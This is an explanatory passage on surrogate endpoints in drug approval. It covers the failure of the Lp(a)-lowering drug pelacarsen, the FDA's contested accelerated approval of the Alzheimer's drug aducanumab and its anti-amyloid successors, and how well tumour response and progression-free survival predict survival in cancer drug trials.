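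Treatment may also have come too late. Roger Blumenthal, a cardiologist at Johns Hopkins University, suggested in NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) that patients may need treatment for longer, or before their arteries have hardened. The people in Lp(a)HORIZON had been exposed to high Lp(a) for decades, and most were taking statins, with an average LDL cholesterol of only about 65 mg/dL. But statins help people who are just as old and ill. Burgess and colleagues had also allowed for the difference between a lifetime of lower Lp(a) and a few years of it, assuming that Lp(a) behaves like LDL. Late treatment would explain the result only if Lp(a) works differently from LDL. Ray speculates that Lp(a) may make plaque more likely to rupture instead of adding to it, and that lowering it may help only people whose other risk factors are uncontrolled.

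The remaining explanation is that Lp(a) is only a marker of something else that causes heart attacks. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist at Yale, stressed the difference between association and cause in HealthDay's *Cardiologists expected this new drug to prevent heart attacks* (2026). The genetic evidence makes the simplest form of this explanation hard to believe, because any hidden cause would have to follow the LPA gene closely. Nissen, Ray and Donald Lloyd-Jones of Boston University all still regard Lp(a) as a likely cause.

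They may well be right, but a biomarker can cause a disease over a lifetime and still be a poor surrogate for what a drug does in five years, as Lp(a) was in these patients. Anyone who applied the alirocumab figures to pelacarsen would have predicted about 30 percent fewer events, which illustrates the risk of relying on patient-level associations.

Serious adverse events were less common on pelacarsen than on placebo, so there is little sign of a hidden harm that could have cancelled out a benefit. Some people once hoped that such a harm had masked a benefit of torcetrapib. According to CNN, Novartis has decided to abandon pelacarsen.

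### More potent drugs still in trials

Olpasiran and lepodisiran, two rivals to pelacarsen, lower Lp(a) by around 95 percent. They use small interfering RNA, another way of destroying the RNA for apolipoprotein(a). Amgen expects the first results for olpasiran in early 2028, and Eli Lilly expects the first results for lepodisiran in March 2029. Lilly's trial has around 17,300 participants, according to ConsultantLive.

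Nissen, who also leads the lepodisiran trial, argues that these drugs are stronger and better tolerated than pelacarsen, and that the new trials include more people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. The difference in participants seems more important. In patients like those in Lp(a)HORIZON, a 95 percent reduction would lower Lp(a) by only about a third more than pelacarsen did. If the benefit is proportional to the reduction, and pelacarsen prevented at most about 10 percent of events, a stronger drug would prevent at most about 13 percent. Pelacarsen also lowered the typical patient's Lp(a) to about half the level that doctors usually call raised, so a threshold that only a stronger drug could reach seems unlikely.

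Tolerability may not be better either. In a mid-stage trial, up to 11.6 percent of people on lepodisiran had injection-site reactions and up to 5.8 percent had clinically meaningful rises in liver enzymes (American College of Cardiology's *A Study of Lepodisiran in Participants With Elevated Lipoprotein(a)* (2025)). After the full pelacarsen results, the investment bank Leerink Partners cut its estimate of olpasiran's chance of success from 50 to 20 percent. A clear benefit in people without established heart disease would support the view that pelacarsen was given too late.

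### Ziltivekimab and inflammation

Novo Nordisk's ziltivekimab also failed, in results presented at the same meeting. The drug blocks interleukin-6, a protein that drives inflammation, and in an earlier trial it had lowered C-reactive protein, the usual blood marker of inflammation, by up to 92 percent. In a large trial of people with atherosclerosis, chronic kidney disease and raised inflammation, it again reduced inflammation but did not prevent major cardiovascular events, The Straits Times reported. There had been good reason to expect a benefit, because *Antiinflammatory Therapy with Canakinumab for Atherosclerotic Disease* (Ridker, Everett and colleagues, 2017) had found that canakinumab, which blocks a different inflammatory protein, reduced cardiovascular events by 15 percent at one dose without changing LDL. Canakinumab lowered C-reactive protein much less than ziltivekimab did,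 so how far an anti-inflammatory drug lowers this marker is a poor guide to whether it will protect the heart.

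## Aducanumab: approval for removing amyloid from the brain

Novartis tested whether pelacarsen prevented heart attacks before trying to sell it, so few people outside the trial took a drug that did not work. Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm) was also tested in two large trials with a clinical endpoint, but they gave conflicting results on whether it helped. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021 because it removed amyloid plaque from the brain. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024 without confirming a benefit. Two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, have slightly slowed patients' decline, so amyloid may be a better surrogate than it seemed in 2021.

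### Amyloid plaques and how doctors measure them

Amyloid beta is a fragment that enzymes in the brain cut from a larger protein. In Alzheimer's disease the fragments clump into plaques between brain cells, sometimes decades before symptoms appear. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up sets off the rest of the disease, including tangles of a second protein, tau, and eventually the death of brain cells. If so, removing amyloid should slow the disease.

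As with Lp(a), the best evidence that amyloid causes disease is genetic. Rare mutations that increase amyloid beta, or make it clump more easily, cause Alzheimer's disease in middle age, and a mutation that reduces it seems to protect against the disease. But many older people have plaques and no symptoms, and symptoms correlate more closely with the amount of tau in the brain than with the amount of amyloid. Amyloid could therefore start the disease but matter much less by the time a patient's memory is failing.

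The first antibodies against amyloid failed in large trials, but this was weak evidence against the amyloid hypothesis. As Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, Biogen's main report on its trials, those antibodies also failed to reduce plaque, and some of the patients had none to begin with.

Doctors can see plaques in a living patient with a PET scan. They inject a radioactive tracer that sticks to plaque, and the scanner maps where it collects. Software then divides the signal from the cortex by the signal from a region with little plaque, usually the cerebellum. Because each tracer gives a different range of ratios, researchers convert the result to Centiloids:

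Centiloids = 100 × (patient's ratio − average in healthy young adults) ÷ (average in typical Alzheimer's patients − average in healthy young adults)

On the Centiloid scale, a healthy young adult scores about 0 and a typical patient with mild Alzheimer's dementia scores about 100. The scale lets researchers compare plaque removal between trials that used different tracers and scanners, according to the review *Clinical amyloid and tau positron emission tomography imaging in Alzheimer's disease*.

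### EMERGE and ENGAGE

Aducanumab is an antibody that binds to clumped amyloid. Biogen tested it in two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in people aged 50 to 85 who had amyloid plaques on a PET scan and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Participants received a randomly assigned high dose, low dose or placebo by infusion every four weeks for 76 weeks.

The main outcome was the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes. As *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* explains, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows them, then rates six areas such as memory, judgment and personal care from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The total runs from 0 to 18, and higher is worse. Biogen expected patients on placebo to worsen by about 2 points and designed the trials to detect a difference of 0.5, which is the gap between very mild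 and mild impairment in one of the six areas.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because a planned interim analysis predicted that they would fail. The analysis pooled the first half or so of the patients, and it assumed that the drug worked equally well in both trials and in patients who enrolled early or late. Later that year Biogen announced that the prediction had been wrong. With the additional data that the investigators had collected by the time the trials stopped, EMERGE was positive at the high dose and ENGAGE was not. The plaque figures below are from the drug's US label:

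| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,638 | 1,647 |
| Average worsening on placebo (points) | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| High dose compared with placebo (95% confidence interval) | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) | +0.03 (−0.26 to +0.33) |
| Low dose compared with placebo (95% confidence interval) | −0.26 (−0.57 to +0.04) | −0.18 (−0.47 to +0.11) |
| Fall in plaque at the high dose | 71% | 59% |

In EMERGE alone, the high dose appeared to slow decline by 22 percent. Averaging the two trials gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a confidence interval that just includes no effect. In ENGAGE, patients on the low dose did slightly better than those on the high dose. This is the opposite of what should happen if removing more plaque helps more, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

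Biogen attributed the ENGAGE result to too few patients receiving enough of the drug. About two-thirds of the participants carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of both Alzheimer's disease and brain swelling from these antibodies. Carriers in the high-dose group originally had a lower target dose than non-carriers. When Biogen raised that target in March 2017, ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more people than EMERGE. According to *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*, 29 percent of patients in EMERGE reached full dosing, compared with 22 percent in ENGAGE.

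That gap is too small to explain the results by itself. Even if all of the benefit in EMERGE came from patients on full dosing, ENGAGE should still have shown about three-quarters of it, or 0.30 points, which is just outside ENGAGE's confidence interval. Dosing may have contributed, but chance probably did too, either by exaggerating the drug's effect in EMERGE or by masking an effect in ENGAGE.

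The main side effect was swelling or bleeding in the brain, seen on MRI scans and called amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). Swelling occurred in 35.2 percent of patients on the high dose, according to McKnight's, and small bleeds in about 19 percent. Alzforum's *Aduhelm Phase 3 Data* reports that 41 percent of patients on the highest dose had some form of ARIA, compared with 10 percent of controls. About a quarter of the patients with swelling had symptoms. The clinicians who rated patients did not know who had swelling, but patients whose doctors paused their infusions could have guessed they were on the drug. That could have affected the score, which depends partly on what patients and their families report.

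### The switch to accelerated approval

In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence for traditional approval. Ten of the 11 members voted no and the other was uncertain. Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, told them the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

Seven months later the FDA did that. *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), a report by the staffs of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, describes what happened in between. The FDA considered only traditional approval until 7 April 2021, when an internal council of experts responded unfavourably. On 26 April senior officials met to discuss accelerated approval instead. The heads of several offices supported it, but the head of the statistics office dissented, arguing that the evidence was too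 weak for any kind of approval. Two days later the FDA told Biogen about the new plan, and on 7 June it approved the drug. It never asked the advisory committee or the internal council whether amyloid was an acceptable surrogate.

In guidance from 2018 that was still in force, the FDA had found "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on amyloid was reasonably likely to predict benefit. The agency told the committees that it had changed its view because of data on aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab, including some that had not been available in November. This explanation is partly fair, since the donanemab results came out in early 2021 and suggested that clearing plaque slowed decline. But new evidence on an important question would have been a good reason to consult the outside experts again.

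The approval also used the surrogate in an unusual way. When the FDA approved didanosine for HIV based on CD4 counts, the trials measuring illness and deaths were still running. With aducanumab, the FDA already had clinical results from two large trials, and it relied on plaque because those results were inconclusive. ENGAGE also provided evidence about the surrogate, since the drug removed most of the plaque in that trial without any sign of benefit.

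Three members of the advisory committee resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in its early stages. The FDA narrowed the label a month later. Biogen had until August 2029 to complete a confirmatory trial.

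### Inquiries, Medicare and the end of the drug

The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, many of them without a proper record. FDA staff and the company also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA's statisticians, who doubted the drug, saw a draft only two or three days before their comments were due. An internal FDA review concluded that the joint document was inappropriate given the disagreement among its staff, but found no evidence that the earlier contacts with Biogen were improper. Biogen quoted the finding about those contacts in its defence, according to HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*. Good Morning America reported that the FDA told ABC News it had based the approval on a scientific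 evaluation of the data.

The inspector general of the US health department then examined 24 drugs to see whether other approvals had similar problems, and raised concerns about three in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. Axios (2025) names them as Aduhelm, the muscular dystrophy drug Exondys 51, and Makena, a brand of hydroxyprogesterone caproate for preventing premature birth. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisers or both, and for two it had considered analyses that the company had not originally planned. The inspector general found no malfeasance or systemic problem, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025). The FDA agreed to keep better records of meetings but rejected a recommendation to define when its accelerated approval council must advise on a drug. The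 inspector general closed that recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, did more than either inquiry to limit the drug's use. Biogen had priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and expected Medicare to cover more than 85 percent of its target patients. Several large hospitals and insurers refused to use or pay for the drug, which earned only $3 million in 2021. Biogen halved the price, but in April 2022 Medicare decided to pay only for patients in approved studies. Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation within weeks.

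In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug works. Biogen said that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness and that it wanted to concentrate on lecanemab, which it sells with the Japanese company Eisai.

### Lecanemab and donanemab

In January 2023, the FDA granted lecanemab accelerated approval for removing amyloid, but its confirmatory trial, Clarity AD, had already shown a benefit, and traditional approval followed in July. Also in January 2023, the FDA refused donanemab accelerated approval because too few patients had taken it for a full year, partly because many had stopped once their plaque cleared. Its maker, Eli Lilly, won traditional approval in 2024 with a larger trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2.

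The table compares these trials with EMERGE, ENGAGE and the two GRADUATE trials of a fourth antibody, Roche's gantenerumab. All figures are differences from placebo after about 18 months, or 27 months for gantenerumab:

| Trial | Drug | Plaque removed (Centiloids) | Difference on the 18-point scale (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENGAGE | Aducanumab, high dose | 54 | +0.03 (−0.26 to +0.33) |
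| GRADUATE II | Gantenerumab | 56 | −0.19 (−0.55 to +0.17) |
| Clarity AD | Lecanemab | 59 | −0.45 (−0.67 to −0.23) |
| EMERGE | Aducanumab, high dose | 64 | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) |
| GRADUATE I | Gantenerumab | 66 | −0.31 (−0.66 to +0.05) |
| TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | Donanemab | 86 | −0.70 (−0.95 to −0.45) |

Lecanemab slowed decline by 27 percent and donanemab by 29 percent. Lecanemab removed about as much plaque as aducanumab, and donanemab clearly removed more. Both drugs caused brain swelling less often than high-dose aducanumab did, in about 13 percent of patients on lecanemab and 24 percent on donanemab, but three people on donanemab died after serious swelling or bleeding.

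### Whether patients notice the difference

Lecanemab's benefit of 0.45 points is slightly less than one step in one of the six areas that the clinician rates. Madhav Thambisetty of the US National Institute on Aging thought individual patients were unlikely to notice it and said many researchers would want a difference of at least a full point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New drug appears to slow Alzheimer's* (2022). Ron Petersen of the Mayo Clinic called the effect modest but meaningful, because even a few months' delay gives a person more time to live independently. Eisai estimated the delay at about five months over the 18-month trial.

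A full point is a demanding standard for a trial this short. Patients on placebo in Clarity AD worsened by only 1.66 points, so a drug would have needed to slow that decline by 60 percent to meet it. A smaller effect could still matter if it kept growing for years, but it could also stay at half a point, which few families would notice.

Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, the summary of a 2026 review, reports that the antibodies had a "trivial" effect on cognition and dementia severity after 18 months. The review pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people on the antibodies and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo, but there was no increase in deaths. The review concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to help patients meaningfully and that researchers should pursue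 other targets.

Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or left the market, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported. The objection is reasonable, because some of those drugs barely removed plaque, and including them dilutes any benefit of removing it. Another meta-analysis, *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*, found a modest but statistically significant benefit that came mainly from lecanemab and donanemab. Even so, patients may not notice the benefit, since lecanemab's result is also below the threshold Thambisetty described.

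Newer data suggest the benefit grows over time, but are much less reliable. In November 2026 researchers reported that about 70 percent of people on lecanemab were still in the early stages of the disease after five years, and estimated that the drug had delayed their decline by 18 months, according to ynet's *התרופה שמאטה אלצהיימר*. For donanemab, the gap between treated and untreated patients doubled between 18 months and three years, according to Geo News' *'Wonder drug' could delay Alzheimer's symptoms for three years* (2026).

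The placebo phase of both trials had ended after 18 months, so researchers had to compare the treated patients with people outside the trials. People who keep attending for infusions for years may be healthier or better supported than those who stop. Results for lecanemab show how large such differences might be. Infosalus' *Lecanemab (Eisai y Biogen) ofrece una tasa de progresión a demencia* (2026) reports Eisai and Biogen's December 2026 announcement that over three years of ordinary use, the rate of progression to dementia was 76 percent lower on the drug. In the randomized trial, patients on lecanemab were only 31 percent less likely to advance to the next stage of the disease.

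Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence judged donanemab's benefits too small to justify its cost, so the National Health Service does not offer it.

### How well plaque removal predicts benefit

Across the six trials, drugs that removed more plaque tended to slow decline more, as expected if amyloid is a useful surrogate. But most of that pattern comes from donanemab at one end and ENGAGE at the other. In the four trials between them, the benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.45 points, with no clear relation to the amount of plaque removed. The drugs in ENGAGE and Clarity AD removed nearly the same amount of plaque, yet ENGAGE found no benefit and Clarity AD found a clear one. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, and PET scans alone could not have predicted which drug would help.

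The companies are more optimistic. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, which Biogen funded and helped write, reports a consistent relationship between amyloid removal and clinical outcomes, both between treatment groups and between individual patients, but states that more research is needed to establish amyloid's validity. In *Amyloid Plaque Reduction as a Surrogate Marker of Efficacy*, Willis, Bhagunde and colleagues (2025), who work for Eisai, used a model fitted to data from lecanemab's trials to link each patient's plaque to their rate of decline. As with viral load, comparisons between individuals are weak evidence because patients whose plaque clears easily may have milder disease.

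The clinical benefit may depend on how many patients lose nearly all of their plaque, and how soon. Only about 27 percent of patients on gantenerumab had cleared their plaque after 27 months, compared with about three-quarters of those on donanemab after 18 months. If so, this difference would explain gantenerumab's failure, and the share of patients who clear their plaque would be a better surrogate than the average reduction. But researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing on a new drug.

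Even the successful drugs had a much larger effect on plaque than on patients' decline. Lecanemab removed roughly 70 percent of the plaque and donanemab about 85 percent, but both slowed decline by less than a third. By the time people have symptoms, other processes seem to cause most of the damage. Treatment might do more if it began earlier, and trials in people who have plaques but no symptoms test that more directly.

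The FDA still accepts a reduction in plaque as grounds for accelerated approval, but its table of surrogates limits this to antibodies. The restriction is sensible given the results for Merck's verubecestat, a pill that blocks an enzyme needed to make amyloid beta. The drug cut amyloid beta in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60 percent, but among people with early symptoms, those on the higher dose declined slightly faster than those on placebo.

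## Cancer drugs: tumour shrinkage and delayed growth in place of survival

Fortune (2024) reported that about 85 percent of accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs. Cancer therefore offers the largest record of what happens after the FDA relies on a surrogate. After at least five years, fewer than half of 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 had led to proof that patients lived longer or better. A surrogate's reliability depends heavily on the type of cancer and the drug. In some cancers, a treatment that delays relapse almost always lengthens life, but in others delayed relapse is barely related to survival. With a few drugs, tumours grew more slowly but more patients died.

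### Response rate, progression-free survival and overall survival

In most solid tumours, a response means that the combined diameter of a patient's main tumours has shrunk by at least 30 percent on a scan. Tumours rarely shrink that much without treatment, so researchers can show without a control group that a drug acts on the cancer. But the response rate does not measure how long the shrinkage lasts. A patient whose tumours shrink by 40 percent for three months counts as a responder, while one whose tumours stay the same size for two years does not. And without a control group, nobody can tell whether responders lived longer because of the drug or because their cancer was already growing more slowly.

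Progression-free survival does capture the effect of a drug that stops a tumour growing without shrinking it. Doctors usually record progression when the combined diameter of the measured tumours has grown by at least 20 percent from its smallest size or when a new tumour appears. The recorded date depends on the scanning schedule, because growth that begins the day after a scan goes unseen until the next one, often six to twelve weeks later. In an open-label trial, a doctor who knows a patient is taking the new drug may also read a borderline scan in its favour. Patients often cannot feel growth of 20 percent, so delaying it may not make them feel any better. The measure also excludes everything that happens after progression, including lasting damage from the drug.

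Overall survival avoids most of these problems because deaths need no interpretation and those from side effects count in full. However, it takes years to measure, and as *Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)* explains, later treatments can hide a benefit. Patients in the control group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows (crossover). Conversely, if control patients do not get the good later treatments available elsewhere, the new drug looks better than it is.

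A real survival benefit can also be too small for a trial to detect. Suppose a drug delays tumour growth from six months to nine, and patients in both groups then live for another two years on average. Survival rises from 30 months to 33. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 190 progressions to detect the delay in growth and more than 3,000 deaths to detect the gain in survival. Defenders of progression-free survival are therefore right that failure to find a survival benefit in a smaller trial is weak evidence against a drug. But such a trial could also miss a modest increase in deaths.

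### How well the surrogates predict survival in different cancers

Researchers test a cancer surrogate by measuring its trial-level association, which is how well treatments' effects on the surrogate predict their effects on survival across many trials. They often report this as the percentage of the variation in survival effects that the effects on the surrogate account for.

Some of the highest figures come from cancers that had not spread. In 2005 Daniel Sargent and colleagues compared 18 trials of drug treatment after surgery for colon cancer, and in 2017 an international group did the same for localized prostate cancer. In 2015 FDA researchers reported almost no association in 14 trials in advanced lung cancer. For myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* (McIntyre, 2024) cites an analysis of trials from 2005 to 2019.

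| Cancer | Surrogate | Variation in survival effects accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Localized prostate cancer | Time until the cancer spreads or the patient dies | About 92% |
| Colon cancer after surgery | Time until relapse or death | About 90% |
| Relapsed or resistant myeloma | Progression-free survival | 58% |
| Myeloma, all stages | Progression-free survival | 43% |
| Advanced non-small cell lung cancer | Response rate | About 9% |
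| Advanced non-small cell lung cancer | Progression-free survival | About 8% |

The pattern makes sense. Patients whose colon cancer returns after surgery often die of it, and those whose cancer never returns are cured, so preventing relapses prevents deaths. In advanced cancer, the disease eventually progresses in nearly every patient, and the drug only delays this.

The lung cancer figures probably understate the value of the surrogates. After their cancer progressed, control patients could take some of the drugs that had the largest effects on tumours, which would have narrowed the survival difference between the groups. The same analysis found that response rate accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in progression-free survival, but neither surrogate predicted overall survival. This is a reason not to treat agreement between surrogates as confirmation that a drug extends survival.

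Companies often argue for a surrogate without any such analysis. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2024), in *Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Health Technology Assessment*, reviewed 47 cancer drug appraisals by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. Eighteen of the appraisals used a total of 37 surrogates. The supporting evidence came from randomized trials for 11 surrogates, observational studies for 7 and clinical opinion for 12. The other 7 had no supporting evidence. The institute still recommended 15 of the 18 treatments for routine use.

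### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks VEGF, a protein that tumours use to grow new blood vessels. The FDA first approved it in 2004 for colorectal cancer. In February 2008 it granted accelerated approval for HER2-negative breast cancer, a common form of the disease, in patients whose cancer had spread. Genentech, the drug's maker, estimated that about 9,000 American breast cancer patients had taken it before this approval, according to *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*.

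The approval relied on one open-label trial, E2100, in which adding bevacizumab to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 months to 11.8. Median overall survival differed by only a month and a half between the two groups, which could easily be due to chance. The FDA required Genentech to submit results from two ongoing trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, which compared bevacizumab with placebo alongside other chemotherapy drugs.

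Both trials found a delay in tumour growth, but a much smaller one. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* gives these figures, along with those of MERiDiAN, a later trial that used paclitaxel again:

| Trial | Chemotherapy | Gain in median progression-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.9 months |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 1.9 months |
| RIBBON-1 | Capecitabine | 2.9 months |
| RIBBON-1 | An anthracycline or a taxane | 1.2 months |
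| MERiDiAN | Paclitaxel | 2.2 months |

In MERiDiAN, patients on the combination went 11.0 months without progression, about as long as in E2100, but those on paclitaxel alone went 8.8 months. Much of the striking result in 2008 therefore came from a control group that did unusually badly, either by chance or because doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. This makes it unlikely that paclitaxel was simply a better partner for bevacizumab, as Genentech could argue.

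None of the first three trials showed longer survival. Crossover might explain this in AVADO, where 40 percent of patients took bevacizumab as a later treatment, and in RIBBON-1, where about 60 percent did. But E2100 did not allow crossover, as *Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer* points out, and it found no significant survival benefit either. *Efficacy and Safety of Bevacizumab Combined with Chemotherapy* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2015) pooled a larger set of trials and found a hazard ratio of 0.75 for progression or death and no significant improvement in survival. Patients on bevacizumab more often had high blood pressure, heart problems and infections with a low white cell count.

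The FDA's drug reviewers recommended withdrawal because the two new trials had not confirmed the size of the original benefit (FDA's *Office Director Memo*). Genentech asked to keep the approval while it ran another trial, and the agency held a two-day hearing in June 2011. Later that year the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the approval, writing that the two trials "have not verified the clinical benefit shown in E2100" (FDA Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*).

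The FDA had never required bevacizumab to lengthen life. It had accepted the side effects for a delay in tumour growth of nearly six months, but would not accept them for a delay of one to three months. Bevacizumab stayed on the market for other cancers, and US treatment guidelines still listed it with paclitaxel for breast cancer four years later.

### Venetoclax and the PI3K inhibitors

Bevacizumab did not appear to shorten lives, but a trial of venetoclax raised the concern that it might. In the BELLINI trial, 291 people with relapsed myeloma took two standard drugs. Two-thirds of them also took venetoclax, which blocks a protein that keeps cancer cells alive, and the rest took a placebo. Patients were more likely to respond on venetoclax, and the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.58, a result that would normally support an approval. But in March 2019 the FDA warned doctors that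 41 of 194 patients on venetoclax had died, compared with 11 of 97 on placebo. Infections accounted for many of the extra deaths.

McIntyre reports that the hazard ratio for death fell from about 2 to 1.19 with longer follow-up. In a trial of this size, a ratio that close to 1 is compatible with no difference in survival, so venetoclax may not have shortened lives on average over the whole trial. There was also no sign that it lengthened them, although it delayed the cancer's growth by about a year.

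Progression-free survival favoured venetoclax even though it counts deaths as events, because most people with relapsed myeloma progress before they die. The measure gives progression and death the same weight, so a drug that prevents more progressions than it causes deaths will still score better. It does not count deaths that occur after progression.

Two other myeloma trials, which added the immunotherapy pembrolizumab to standard drugs, were stopped early because of excess deaths. The hazard ratios for death were 1.61 and 2.06. Progression-free survival was neither better nor worse with pembrolizumab at that point, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the excess deaths.

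The same problem occurred with a whole class of drugs, the PI3K inhibitors, which block an enzyme that helps cancerous white blood cells survive. The FDA approved several of them for slow-growing lymphomas because tumours shrank in trials without a control group. When companies ran randomized trials, progression-free survival improved but overall survival tended to be worse. Serious infections and inflammation of the lungs and bowel were among the likely causes. Patients with these lymphomas often live for many years, so even a small rate of fatal side effects can outweigh the benefit. In April 2022 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future drugs of this class should need randomized trials for approval. Companies withdrew most of the lymphoma approvals.

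### Minimal residual disease in myeloma

Myeloma also has a surrogate endpoint that gained support from a large collection of trial data. After treatment, ordinary tests may miss cancer cells that remain in a patient's bone marrow. Tests for minimal residual disease can find about one cancer cell among 100,000 marrow cells. Researchers wanted to use a negative result on these tests as an endpoint because median survival has reached eight to ten years by some estimates, so a trial that waits for deaths can take longer than a drug's useful life.

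Two research groups took pooled data to the FDA. The University of Miami's analysis covered 8 trials with 4,907 newly diagnosed patients, and one by an International Myeloma Foundation team covered 20 trials with 12,926 patients, some of them with relapsed disease. Both found that, among individual patients, having no detectable cancer cells was strongly associated with going longer without progression and living longer.

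The association was much weaker across trials. Treatments that cleared more patients of detectable cancer cells showed some tendency toward longer progression-free survival but no significant tendency toward longer overall survival. In its own analysis, the FDA described the relationship with progression-free survival as weak and found no sign of one with overall survival.

The advisory committee nevertheless voted 12 to 0 in April 2024 to support the endpoint. The vote is easier to defend because the committee was asked only about accelerated approval, which does not require a validated surrogate. A company can also continue the same randomized trial after approval and use later results on progression and survival to confirm the benefit. In addition, 20 trials are not many for detecting an effect on survival when patients go on to take several other drugs.

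Still, CD4 counts in HIV had the same weakness. They were much better at predicting how patients would fare than at predicting which drug would help them. BELLINI is a troubling example, because venetoclax also cleared detectable cancer cells in more patients than placebo did.

### What happened to 46 accelerated approvals

The best-known count of how these approvals turned out is *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, *JAMA*, 2024). Liu and colleagues used FDA records to find every cancer drug given accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. They looked closely at the 46 uses with more than five years of follow-up. They counted a use as beneficial if a confirmatory trial showed longer survival or better quality of life.

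Twenty of the 46 (43 percent) met that standard, 19 did not, and seven had no results yet. The FDA had converted 29 (63 percent) to regular approval, so nine gained it without showing either benefit. Ten had been withdrawn. According to McIntyre's account of the study, seven of the converted drugs improved survival but not quality of life and six improved quality of life but not survival, which leaves seven that improved both. So only 14 of the 46 (30 percent) had been shown to lengthen life.

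The FDA often accepted a second surrogate as confirmation. Of the 48 conversions to regular approval during the decade, 19 relied on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival and 7 on response rate, with or without its duration. The remaining one went ahead despite a negative confirmatory trial. None of the conversions before 2021 relied on response rate, but 7 of the next 19 did. The lung cancer drug capmatinib, for example, received accelerated approval in 2020 based on response rates in 97 patients, and regular approval two years later based on similar response rates in 160. Neither group had a control arm, so the extra patients made the estimated response rate more precise but could not show whether the drug prolonged survival.

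Steve Usdin objected in BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* that a lack of survival data does not show that a drug fails to extend survival. His best example is imatinib (Gleevec), which turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a fatal disease into a manageable one. The FDA approved it on surrogates, and nobody has run or will run a randomized trial of its effect on survival. Two of the drugs that Liu and colleagues cited as unproven treat the same leukaemia, and McIntyre notes that the FDA considers their surrogates validated.

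Usdin is right about those two drugs, so 43 percent is best read as the share with proven benefit. The share that helps patients is probably higher. But his argument gives little support to a drug like capmatinib, where the surrogate is weaker and no comparison with other treatment exists. The oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, who was not involved in the study, thought five years should be long enough for a definitive answer (TRT World).

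Other counts that use similar definitions give similar results. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020, many of them the same ones, and found evidence of longer survival for 30 percent, no evidence for 33 percent and an unknown effect for 37 percent. In a review of the pathway's first 25 years, the FDA reported that more than half of its cancer approvals had a confirmed benefit, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*. The FDA's figure is higher partly because the agency can count delayed tumour growth as a benefit.

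Confirmation also does not always apply to the patients for whom the FDA first approved the drug. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the approved use changed, often to an earlier stage of the same cancer, where companies find it easier to enrol patients.

### Regular approvals without a confirmatory trial

Brian Shkabari and colleagues, whose July 2026 *JAMA* study found that most cancer approvals were regular ones based on surrogates, examined 385 approvals of drugs for adult cancers from 2006 to 2025. Only a little over a quarter were accelerated. RAPS gives the change in the main endpoint behind the approvals:

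| Main endpoint | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Response rate | 10.0% | 42.6% |

Over the same period, the share of approvals based on a trial with no control group rose from 12.9 to 37.2 percent. Shkabari and colleagues argue that the FDA should grant more of these approvals through the accelerated pathway, so that companies have to run confirmatory trials.

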